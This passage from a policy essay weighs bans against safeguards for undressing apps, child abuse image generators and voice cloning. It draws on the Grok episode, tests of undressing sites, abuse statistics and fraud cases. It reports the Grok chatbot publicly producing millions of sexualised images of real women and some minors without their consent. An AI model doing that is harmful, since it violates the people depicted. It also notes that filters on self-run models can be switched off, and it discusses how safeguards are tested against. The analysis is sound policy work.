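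The rule has since narrowed. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices of infringement by its subscribers over about two years. By their count, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that period. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict and held that a provider is liable only if it encourages infringement or its service is tailored to infringement. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for users' infringements, and notes that Congress could change the rule (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

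If lawmakers applied this test to intimate images, they would ban dedicated undressing apps but allow every general image editor, even one whose owner knows that customers use it to undress people and does nothing. The EU's foreseeable-outcome test is stricter because it requires safeguards even from a provider that never wanted the misuse.

The copyright test suits copyright, where the usual injury is lost income, and Universal and Disney could not prove even that. It measures how much lawful use a tool has but not how bad the unlawful use is, so it treats the abuse of a child the same as a film studio's lost income. For intimate images, the better test is how much honest users would lose without a particular tool, given the alternatives. Adults who want erotic pictures of themselves can use a camera, or a service that checks who they are. An undressing app that works on strangers offers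 them almost nothing extra, so they would lose little if it were banned.

Hartzog, a law professor, and the philosopher Evan Selinger also challenge the idea of legitimate value in their writing on facial recognition, software that identifies people by matching their faces against a database. *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* argues that even the pleasant uses do damage, because they accustom people to the technology and so prepare the way for mass surveillance. This argument has some force against undressing apps, which can make a cruel act look like a joke. But it is too broad as a general principle. Ordinary photo retouching also accustoms people to altered bodies, and few people would ban it for that reason.

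### Failing safeguards

Penalties and lawsuits are the gentlest safeguards on honest users, who never notice them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), a work of legal economics, compares making people pay for harm they have done with regulating them beforehand. It identifies four factors for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether that person might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

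Liability works well when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than an official would, and it is cheap to administer because courts act only after something goes wrong. It works badly when the person responsible has no money or is hard to find, since someone who never expects to pay has little reason to take care. Shavell concluded from these factors that the ordinary accidents of tort law are best left mainly to liability, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

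Liability is poorly suited to fake intimate images. A fifteen-year-old cannot pay damages for what he has done to a classmate, and she may never learn who made the picture. The person behind an anonymous website can close it and open another under a new name. Shavell's reasoning is therefore a good argument for acting before the harm occurs, but a much weaker one for choosing a ban over a compulsory consent check, which also comes before the harm.

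Shavell's reasoning is weaker for sellers who are hard to find, because a seller too well hidden to sue is usually too well hidden to fine. Against such sellers, regulation has an advantage over lawsuits mainly where it can act on somebody else, such as an app store or a payment firm, that has an address and money to lose. Liability may work quite well for large platforms, since they can pay, victims can find them, and they know their own systems better than any regulator does. In a companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither method alone reduces risk as much as it should and that using both is generally best.

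Consent checks are the obvious safeguard for tools that copy a person's likeness. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that for facial recognition such checks cannot work even if companies carry them out honestly. They say that nobody can know what will happen to a record of their face in ten years, so their agreement means little. People also have a shared interest in being able to walk through a town without strangers identifying them, which individual decisions do not protect, even when well informed. In *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, Hartzog adds that faces, unlike fingerprints, are hard to hide and can be recorded from far away. He and Selinger conclude that facial recognition should be banned.

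The part about understanding applies poorly to generative tools. A woman can understand what she is agreeing to if a service asks to make one nude picture of her, and the EU's ban depends on her being able to. The problem is that the person who clicks "I agree" is usually somebody else. A service could fix much of this, for example by asking the person in the photograph to make a short live video. The part about shared interests applies better. Once any holiday photograph can be turned into a nude, women and girls have a reason to take their pictures offline even if nobody has targeted them, and one woman's consent to a picture of herself does nothing for the others. But this supports a ban only on tools that work without consent, because a tool that reliably checks consent does not cause the problem.

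The remaining safeguards act on the model and its output. Filters have improved a good deal since 2023, but removing harmful material from the training data may not help much here, because drawing a naked body is surely a relatively simple ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), early evidence suggests that such removal works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

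Supporters of safeguards can answer that these are all problems with today's technology, while a ban that Parliament passes because of this year's failures may stay in force for decades. For a hosted editor whose owner has money and a reputation, I think this answer succeeds and the premise that safeguards fail is false.

Cheaper and more accurate filters won't stop the seller of an undressing app, who will never install a good one, or someone who runs a model at home and can switch the filter off. Whether safeguards fail therefore depends more on who controls the tool than on how good the filters are.

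A safeguard can also be useful without stopping the misuse. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a hidden mark or a log of requests lets a platform recognise a picture later, or the police trace it, with almost no burden on honest users. This is one argument against bans. If a ban drives people from a hosted service that keeps logs to a private model that keeps none, the police lose evidence.

### A line that can be drawn

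Anderljung and Hazell's third case, after toxins and harmful images, is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to a chosen person while posing as someone they trust. A fraudulent email from a "colleague" reads much like a genuine one, or like marketing, so a language model that refused to write such messages would also refuse a great deal of ordinary correspondence. They therefore put most of their hope in better defences for recipients, such as software that flags an unfamiliar sender whose address resembles a contact's. A ban on writing persuasive emails would have no sensible boundary, and a cloned voice that asks a relative for money raises the same difficulty.

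Fake intimate images are easier to define, because everything except the person's consent can be checked from the picture. The tools that make them are harder to define, because a definition based on capability would cover every good image editor, and one based on stated purpose would encourage sellers to lie.

Courts, however, have some experience with defendants who lie about their intentions. The judges in *Grokster* looked at the firms' advertisements, internal emails and income, much as a British jury can with an undressing app. Anderljung and Hazell see an advantage in leaving the edges of a rule somewhat vague. Drivers who know where the speed cameras are slow down only there, and tax authorities similarly avoid disclosing how they detect fraud. Sellers could use a very exact definition of a nudification tool to build one that falls just outside it.

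Vagueness harms honest developers, though. A small firm that cannot tell whether its editor is legal, and that could face a ruinous fine, will block images of swimwear, breastfeeding and Renaissance paintings to be safe. The harm is small if the ban covers only dedicated tools, since few honest firms build anything near the legal boundary, but it grows quickly as the ban extends to general tools.

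Lawmakers have mostly avoided the difficulty by regulating what people do with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law. One clear advantage of a rule about capabilities is that an authority can test a system before its release, whereas it can punish a use only after it happens. For example, a tester could ask an image editor a thousand times to undress consenting volunteers in photos and count how often it succeeds.

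But such a test would give the same result for an unfiltered general editor and an undressing app. It is a good way to check whether a provider has met a duty to install safeguards. To decide which tools no safeguard could make acceptable, an authority also needs evidence of what each tool is sold for.

### A real reduction in misuse

Anderljung and Hazell answer the common objection that only law-abiding people obey bans. Discussing toxins, they argue that it is still good to reduce the number of people able to do harm, even if some determined people train their own models. This argument is stronger for undressing apps than for chemical weapons, because a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate on a whim is not determined, and having to spend half an hour installing software may stop him.

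Safeguards would also stop many such boys, however, so it isn't enough for a ban to be better than nothing. Let H be the harm that misuse would do without any rule, and V the value that honest users get from the tool. A ban stops a share b of the harm and destroys a share c_b of the value. Safeguards stop a share g of the harm and destroy a share c_g of the value. E is the extra cost of enforcing the ban instead of the safeguards. The ban is the better rule if

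(b − g)H > (c_b − c_g)V + E

The left side is the additional harm the ban prevents, and the right side is the additional value it destroys plus the additional cost of enforcement.

The figures in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. In all three cases, H is 100 and E is 5. Safeguards stop 40 per cent of the harm and remove 5 per cent of the tool's value to honest users, while the ban removes all of that value.

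| Case | Value to honest users (V) | Share of harm the ban stops (b) | Left side | Right side | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche tool, effective ban | 10 | 0.7 | 30 | 14.5 | Ban |
| Popular tool | 200 | 0.6 | 20 | 195 | Safeguards |
| Niche tool, leaky ban | 10 | 0.45 | 5 | 14.5 | Safeguards |

Banning the popular tool still stops more misuse than safeguards do, but honest users lose far too much. The ban would be the better choice if honest users could recover more than seven-eighths of the value from substitutes. It would also be better, narrowly, if the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, because the left side would then be 200 and the right side 195. The copyright test for dual-use tools would protect the popular tool at either level of harm, since that test does not depend on H.

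The leaky ban prevents 45 units of harm and destroys 10 units of value, so it easily passes Anderljung and Hazell's ratio test, which compares a measure with doing nothing. But it is worse than safeguards, which would stop nearly as much harm and destroy far less value. On these figures, a ban has to stop more than 54.5 per cent of the harm to do better than safeguards. Even if the tool had no legitimate value, a ban that stopped 45 per cent would only match them, because the cost of enforcement would offset the little extra harm it prevented.

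A ban on a model with public weights risks losing nearly all of the model's value while preventing little more harm than safeguards would. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a ban will persuade honest firms and hobbyists to stop using the model, but people who want to make fake nudes of strangers will keep their copies.

Safeguards also get weaker once the weights are public, which strengthens the case for a ban. If safeguards stopped just 10 per cent of the harm, a ban would need to stop 24.5 per cent. The choice depends on the gap between these percentages, which a legislator cannot work out from knowing only that a ban leaks or only that filters are easy to remove.

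RAND, an American research institute, attempted this kind of calculation for a real policy that would make companies in the EU screen orders for synthetic DNA. It counted the cost of compliance and the value of legitimate research that screening would delay, alter, prevent or drive abroad. It weighed these against the expected reduction in harm from accidents and deliberate misuse. Its model allowed for people who keep trying and for those who order from suppliers outside the EU, which is like downloading an AI model from a foreign host.

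### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality assumes that harm and value can be measured on the same scale, which many people would reject. Someone who believes a woman has a right not to appear in sexual images without her consent will not accept that enough enjoyment for enough customers could outweigh that right. Rights can also count against a ban, since a court may strike one down for restricting lawful expression even if it would prevent much more harm than the value it would remove.

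It also adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. Customers of undressing tools get whatever benefit there is, while the people in the photographs, mostly women and girls, bear the harm without having chosen it. A legislator could reasonably give their losses more weight, a moral judgement that can decide the result. If she counted each unit of harm three times, the left side for the leaky ban would rise from 5 to 15, and the ban would come out ahead by half a unit.

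Finally, nobody knows b in advance. Suppose a legislator thinks that a ban on the niche tool is equally likely to stop 45 or 70 per cent of the harm. On average it would stop 57.5 per cent, which gives 17.5 for the ban against 14.5 for safeguards, so she should vote for the ban while accepting an even chance that it turns out worse. Because she can repeal a failed ban but cannot undo a decision to wait if developers publish the weights in the meantime, she has a reason to act earlier than the averages alone would suggest. The value of a tool is uncertain too, and mistakes about it are harder to notice, because nobody can count the uses that people would have found for a banned tool. RAND had the same problem with DNA screening and could describe its long-term effects on innovation only in words, not numbers.

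## Nudification tools and models made for child abuse imagery

The case for a ban is strongest against undressing apps, partly because their sellers barely hide the apps' purpose. *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh's article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, quotes a public post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour "or a girl you know" without clothes. AlgorithmWatch reported the post, and X replied that the post did not violate its policies.

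### What the fakes do to people

Julie, a 31-year-old journalist in Rio de Janeiro, found more than 20 accounts posting Grok-made nudes of her in early 2026. Whenever she steps into a lift full of men, she now wonders which of them have seen the pictures. The police acted as if she were overreacting because the photos were fake. Her story is one of 25 that *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* (Ornelas, 2026) analyses. Annie, a sex worker from Poland, had an ex-girlfriend who sent fake nudes of her to her family. The pictures spread online, and Annie had to move because the originals showed parts of her house and neighbourhood. All the sex workers interviewed had lost income because they were now afraid to advertise. Ornelas works for a sex workers' rights organisation and spoke to people who were willing to talk, so the article is good evidence of the kinds of harm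 that occur but not of how common they are.

This harm doesn't depend on anyone being fooled, and researchers working on defences have largely overlooked it. In *Position*, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) read 39 heavily cited papers on defences against deepfakes. Thirty-four never mentioned sexual images, five mentioned them in passing, and none designed a defence for them. Most of the research aims to tell real pictures from synthetic ones, which is little help to Julie because forums that trade in sexual fakes already label them as fake.

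### How many people are affected

The numbers are much weaker evidence than the testimony. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that searches for child abuse images and gets them taken down. Its latest AI report, *Harm without limits* (2026), cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL in 11 countries. According to the study, at least 1.2 million children in those countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year, including one child in 25 in the worst-affected countries. The total must be scaled up from a survey. The charity also reports that 12 per cent of British 13- to 17-year-olds have seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because a whole class can see the same picture.

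Politicians are easier to study because their names are public. In late September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" or covert photographs. They got results for 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men. These counts include everyone "depicted in or associated with" such material. Only eight members, all women, had fake sexual images online at the time, or roughly one in 35 of the female members.

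Another 22 members appeared on what the audit calls gateway sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing tool. The remaining results were mostly forum requests, or search records for pages that had been removed or perhaps never existed. Some members fell into several groups. The one-in-six figure therefore mainly measures how many women's names these sites use to attract customers, which is alarming in itself, rather than how many women have been undressed in fake images. The audit could also have missed fakes, because it did not cover private chats.

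The best-known statistic in this field is among the least reliable. The Internet Watch Foundation says that nude deepfakes make up around 98 per cent of all deepfakes, citing a 2024 report by Internet Matters. Qiwei and colleagues write that "up to 98%" of deepfake *videos* are pornographic, citing a 2023 report by Security Hero. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research organisation AI Forensics, uses the same 2023 report for its claims that deepfakes have risen 550 per cent since 2019 and that 99 per cent of them target women and girls. A count of videos from 2023 has almost certainly become a claim about every kind of deepfake in 2026. That count predates the image editors that now make most fakes easy to produce, and it does not measure what share of today's altered pictures, cloned voices and fraudulent advertisements is sexual.

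### Grok, from August 2025 to January 2026

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to the website version of its chatbot Grok that produced adult content, including full nudity. On X, which xAI also owns, people increasingly asked Grok's public account to undress women in photographs. Grok usually did so publicly, under the woman's own post, and users did not have to bypass a filter.

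On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before, in their New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They had two AI models sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026) had already done a similar analysis of 20,000 images for AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000.

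| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to early January | People in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or 3 million |

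All three counts include pictures in swimwear, which the EU's ban doesn't cover. None measured consent, and some of the people shown must have been willing, as Musk was. The counts are good evidence that a mainstream service sexualised people on an enormous scale, but they don't reliably show how many images broke the law.

Later writers have overstated these findings. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number matches an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found 101 *sexualised* images of children in its sample of 20,000 and scaled that up to the 4.6 million images in its period. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and because the definition included swimwear, some of those images would not meet a legal definition of abuse material. Among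 images of people who seemed to be 18 or younger, Bouchaud found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Even the lowest of these estimates would be a serious failure.

Qiwei and colleagues go further, suggesting that intimate fakes probably account for more than half of all generative AI use. Their main new evidence is the Grok counts, which cover one account on one platform for a week or two and measure what people in the images are wearing. Bouchaud estimated that a quarter or more of the messages to Grok requested images, so image requests may not have been the majority even on that account.

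X first responded by limiting image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism (2026) reported that subscribers could still use Grok to undress strangers in images. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that free users could also still reach the same model through a website and a phone app.

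In mid-January X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people into bikinis or other revealing clothing. The change mostly worked. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the end of December to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

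On 20 January, AI Forensics could still use Grok's app and website to make sexualised images of individuals. Months later, Grok was still hosting such fakes, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

I don't think this shows that safeguards fail for a service run by a large company. Within about two weeks, X removed most of the problem from its own platform with a restriction it could have installed before the scandal. It had lacked the will to do so. Vergnolle cites reporting based on internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Voluntary safeguards failed badly, which is a good argument for making safeguards compulsory and applying them to every way of accessing a model at once.

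Regulators moved quickly at first. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026. By 12 January Ofcom had begun an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. X introduced its broader restriction that same week, probably partly because of this pressure.

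Decisions have taken much longer. In December 2026 Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the Commission's case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced the law it had. Enforcement would certainly have helped on X, but AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where the most explicit images came from. The new ban covers both.

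### Sites that never wanted a safeguard

Dedicated undressing sites are a clearer failure. In late 2025 Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, tested ten that ranked high on overview pages. It used AI-generated pictures of two women, aged 20 and 30, and two girls, aged about 14 and 6, none of whom were real. Some sites displayed a notice that users must have permission, but none checked whether the person pictured had agreed. Most accepted the pictures of children and produced nudes from them. The only age checks on customers were a pop-up or a line in the terms of use.

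Two sites refused a picture of a young-looking girl, so such sites can screen uploads, at least for apparent age. The lack of any consent check is easier to explain by profit than by technical limits, since these sites give away a few pictures and then sell credits or subscriptions.

One of the ten tools in the same test was near the legal boundary. It belonged to a company that also offers background removal and photo enhancement. Requests for nudity produced an error, but requests for lingerie or a bikini worked. That site may well be lawful under the EU's definition of intimate parts, however unpleasant the results are for the woman shown. AI Forensics would draw the boundary wider because people also use these tools to remove Muslim women's headscarves, a violation that doesn't depend on nudity. But a ban on tools that change clothing without consent would cover most photo editors. Nudity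 is a workable boundary for a rule against tools, and the law can deal with headscarf removal through a rule against the act itself.

Other sellers disguise their tools. A researcher at AlgorithmWatch told Ornelas that many undressing apps look at first like something else, such as a romantic companion app. To identify one, an authority has to open the app and try it, which takes staff time but isn't especially hard.

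### Removal after the fact

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Britain also has a 48-hour rule, but Shultz and colleagues found no fixed deadline in EU law.

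The 48 hours begin when somebody complains. Before that, the victim has to learn that the picture exists, which she may never do if it stays in a private chat, and find where people have posted it. By the time the platform acts, her classmates have seen it. The boy who made it can make another in a minute, and the new picture will not match the digital fingerprint that platforms use to block copies of the old one. Ding and colleagues object that the Act covers only distribution, so victims have to search for the pictures while the tools that make them stay available. Much of the Grok wave would probably have fallen outside the Act anyway, because a bikini picture does not meet its definition of an intimate image.

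Removal is also incomplete. In June 2026 authorities seized a large site for sexual fakes, but more than three months later Google still returned results from it for the names of ten members of the European Parliament. Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. Such measures are worth having, since an image that disappears after a day does less damage than one that an employer finds five years later, but they can't replace a rule on the tools.

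### What willing adults would lose

Undressing apps have no positive use on pictures of children or strangers, but adults can have good reasons to make nude images of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's statement that "there is no positive use case for these tools" is therefore too sweeping. Qiwei and colleagues, who want far more protection for victims, count artistic nudity that people make of themselves with AI as safe, because the lack of consent makes an image abusive. Someone might want a nude portrait without undressing in front of a photographer, or with a scar removed. A sex worker might want pictures for an advertisement without paying for a studio.

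None of them needs an app that works on any photograph. A general image generator could serve them if it confirmed their age with a live-video check and an identity document. Verified consent would then be the safeguard, and the tool could stay legal.

A check like this would turn away nearly all of a typical site's customers. Suppose a site receives 10,000 uploads, of which 500 show the customer and 9,500 show somebody else. These figures are invented, but few people would pay a stranger's website for nude images of themselves. If the check wrongly passes one in 100 of the pictures of other people and wrongly rejects one in ten honest customers, the site makes 450 legitimate images and 95 abusive ones. Abuse falls from 95 per cent of its output to about 17 per cent. For most of today's sites, a strict duty to verify consent would therefore have the same effect as a ban, while a duty that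 a ticked box could satisfy would have no effect.

A consent check cannot detect coercion, since a violent partner can hold the phone up to a woman's face and tell her to blink. Consent to making a picture also doesn't cover sending it to colleagues, and a company that stores identity documents beside nudes would be an attractive target for blackmailers. Ornelas adds that the models behind these apps were trained on nude photographs, some of them scraped from pornographic sites without permission. A customer can consent to the use of her own face, but she cannot consent on behalf of the women in those photographs.

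I still think consent is the right test for adults. Coercion and blackmail are real problems, but they also happen with ordinary cameras, and scraped training data should be handled by a rule about training data. A state that banned every tool for making sexual images of real adults, whether or not the tool verifies consent, would need a further argument, such as that companies will never run the checks honestly. The Dutch test makes that worry reasonable but doesn't prove it.

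Art and satire need the tools even less. An artist who wants a nude figure can invent one. A cartoonist can draw a naked prime minister, and people will get the joke because it is a drawing. A photographic fake adds the possibility that somebody will believe it or enjoy it as pornography, and neither does much for satire. The European Parliament audit doesn't look like a record of satire either, since the targets come from all the main political groups and 46 of the 50 are women.

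### Images of child abuse

Consent cannot justify child abuse imagery, since neither a child nor a parent on the child's behalf can agree to it. The remaining questions are who is harmed when the child may not exist, and what to do about the few people who have a good reason to handle these tools.

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The charity reports this as a rise of 26,385 per cent, a figure that is so large because the 2024 count was so small. Under the British grading system, 65 per cent of the AI videos fell into the most severe category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. Among the images for which analysts recorded the children's sex, 97 per cent showed girls.

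These counts cover what the charity's analysts found or received, so they depend on how hard people looked. They probably understate the total, because analysts label an image as AI-made only when its source or metadata indicates this, and the best fakes now pass for photographs.

Much of this material depicts real victims. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models, some of which reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims or child actors. One survivor, whom the charity calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight, and her abuser's pictures of her spread online. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on those pictures and give the models away. Anyone who keeps a copy can go on generating new abuse imagery of her.

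Some people argue that wholly invented images might keep offenders away from real children. The Internet Watch Foundation replies that there is no evidence for this and cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children. Of 5,171 respondents who viewed child abuse material, 44 per cent said it had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37 per cent said they had sought it. But the respondents chose to answer, and the survey can't separate the effect of the images from the inclinations of the people who look for them. It also doesn't compare invented images with photographs.

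A better reason to ban the invented images as well is that they hinder investigations. Police who find a photorealistic picture have to work out whether the child exists and needs rescuing. Every convincing fake takes up some of their time, and an offender can claim that a real recording is synthetic. This harm occurs even if the fakes don't influence anyone who sees them.

Safeguards on hosted services seem to deter this group from using them. Analysts saw forum users warn each other off Grok and similar services because a company might identify them, and some forums banned people who tried. They prefer models they run themselves, which no company monitors. A rule that only required providers to install filters would therefore miss the most committed offenders. A ban on making and possessing the generators would let police charge them, even if it didn't fully stop copying.

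A ban is easy to apply to a model that somebody trained on abuse images and labelled accordingly, but it is becoming less useful. The charity reports that some newer general models can produce a convincing likeness from a single reference picture without extra training. As that ability spreads, fewer offenders will need a specially trained model, and protecting children will depend more on whether general image models block these requests.

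Somebody has to test whether general models refuse to make child abuse imagery. Only child-protection bodies have a strong claim to do this testing where the law otherwise forbids it, and Britain has created a way to authorise them, which the Internet Watch Foundation welcomed. They need permission to try to make general models produce such imagery, before and after release, and to keep seized models long enough to learn which images came from them, but they rarely need a purpose-built generator. Testers can lawfully check whether a model makes sexual images of adults at all, but that can't establish whether it will still refuse to make them of children when users try to get around its safeguards.

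Giving permits to a handful of organisations preserves nearly all of this value, so it does little to weaken the case for a ban. The Internet Watch Foundation could hold one, since it has the expertise and already has legal permission to view and keep child abuse images. But its members include AI developers, and it offers to audit their products, so a government that relies on it should require it to publish how often each model failed, including its members' models.

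## Voice cloning

Voice cloning has many legitimate users, including people who are losing their speech to illness. Criminals use it mainly to steal money. A ban would therefore harm legitimate users much more than a ban on nudification apps does, because those apps have very few of them.

### From a recording to a copied voice

A typical cloning system has two parts. The first is a speaker encoder, a neural network that reduces a recording to a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Nvidia's TitaNet encoder, for example, uses 192 numbers. Developers train encoders to recognise people by voice, so two recordings of one person saying different things produce more similar embeddings than recordings of two people.

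Engineers compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The first bracket multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The second treats each list as an arrow and multiplies the arrows' lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the arrows point the same way. If embeddings had only two entries, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

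The second part generates speech. In training, it receives a transcript and an embedding of the speaker's voice, and learns to reproduce the recording. After training on enough speakers, it can read any text aloud in the voice described by an embedding, even if that voice was not in its training data.

The system in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) can work from the embedding without a transcript of the recording. Its clones are often easier to understand than real people. In Danish, for example, speech-recognition software got about 10 per cent of words wrong in the clones and about 12 per cent in real recordings. Some systems can also take a transcript and treat the new text as a continuation of the same speech. In *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), this raised the similarity between clone and original from 0.75 to 0.80 on one test.

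A few seconds of recorded speech, such as a voicemail greeting, is enough to clone a voice. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), cloned speech received an average rating of 3.87 out of 5 for likeness to the original speaker when the system had two seconds of speech to work from, 4.02 with six seconds and 4.03 with eight.

### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said yes 83 per cent of the time. The figure was 100 per cent for two real clips of one person and 11 per cent for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not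 saying yes to everything.

Another 300 people heard single clips, half of them cloned, and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In earlier studies, mostly of weaker cloning software, people were 70 to 80 per cent accurate.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners judged cloned voices to be human almost as often as real ones. They made 40 clones from about four minutes of speech each and mixed them with 40 real voices. Fifty British listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices to be human. In a second test, 50 new listeners also heard AI voices that didn't copy a real person. They judged 70 per cent of the clones, 72 per cent of the real voices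 and only about 40 per cent of the invented voices to be human.

Neither experiment quite resembles a fraudulent phone call. The listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas a mother knows her son's voice. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and background noise from both the real recordings and the clones, which took away some clues. But the listeners who judged whether voices were real knew that some were fake, and they weren't under the stress of being told that their son was in jail. The data in the British study date from October 2024, and cloning systems have improved since.

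### Patients, performers and narrators

In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in a clone of her own voice, made from recordings of her earlier speeches. People who have motor neurone disease or face surgery on the larynx can record themselves while they still speak clearly and later type what they want the clone to say. Patients who didn't do this in time may still have a few old videos, which are useful because a voice can be cloned from a short sample. Patients can communicate with any speech synthesiser, but they need cloning to speak to their families in their own voices.

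There aren't many such patients. Motor neurone disease affects about 5,000 people in Britain at any one time, and not all of them will want a clone. But the benefit to each patient who does is large, and an invented voice can't provide it.

Cloning also helps people whose speech is hard to understand. Speech-recognition software works poorly for them because it was trained on few voices like theirs, and recording hours of training material is exhausting for them. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) describes generating that material from a single recording of each speaker. The clones stayed close to the real voice for several speakers, but one speaker's clones varied so much that software might confuse them with other people's voices.

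The larger commercial uses are editing, film dubbing and narration, as Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told a US Senate committee (Brookman, 2025, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*). A podcaster can correct a wrong date without re-recording the sentence, and an actor can be heard in her own voice in a language she doesn't speak. Performers can also license their voices. The reading app Speechify offers those of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow.

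Many of these uses, including audiobooks, advertisements and screen readers for blind people, work well with an invented voice instead of a real person's. A ban on cloning would not affect those products but would end the actor's dubbing and Snoop Dogg's contract.

### Fraud and fake calls

In the "grandparent scam", a caller claims to be a young relative who has crashed a car or landed in jail and needs money at once. Fraudsters used to imitate the voice roughly, but now they can copy it from a video on social media. Companies are targets too. In 2019 the managing director of a British energy firm sent about $240,000 to Hungary because he thought his boss had ordered it by phone. Newer software lets criminals speak in someone else's voice live, so they can answer questions.

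In the best-known political case, in January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs, a service that cost as little as $5 a month. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the phone company that transmitted the calls $1 million. Prosecutors also charged Kramer with two dozen crimes, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

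Official statistics measure how much people lose to impostors but give little information about voice cloning. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, groups all kinds of impostors together. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, separates out complaints that mention AI but doesn't distinguish cloned voices from AI-written messages or fake videos.

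| Reported losses in 2025 | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | All impersonation, with or without AI |
| Fraudulent payment requests to businesses (FBI) | $3.05 billion | All cases, with or without AI |
| All complaints that mention AI (FBI) | $893 million | Text, pictures, video and voice |
| of which investment scams | $632 million | Mass-produced chats and fake celebrity endorsements |
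| of which payment requests to businesses | $30 million | AI-written emails and cloned voices |
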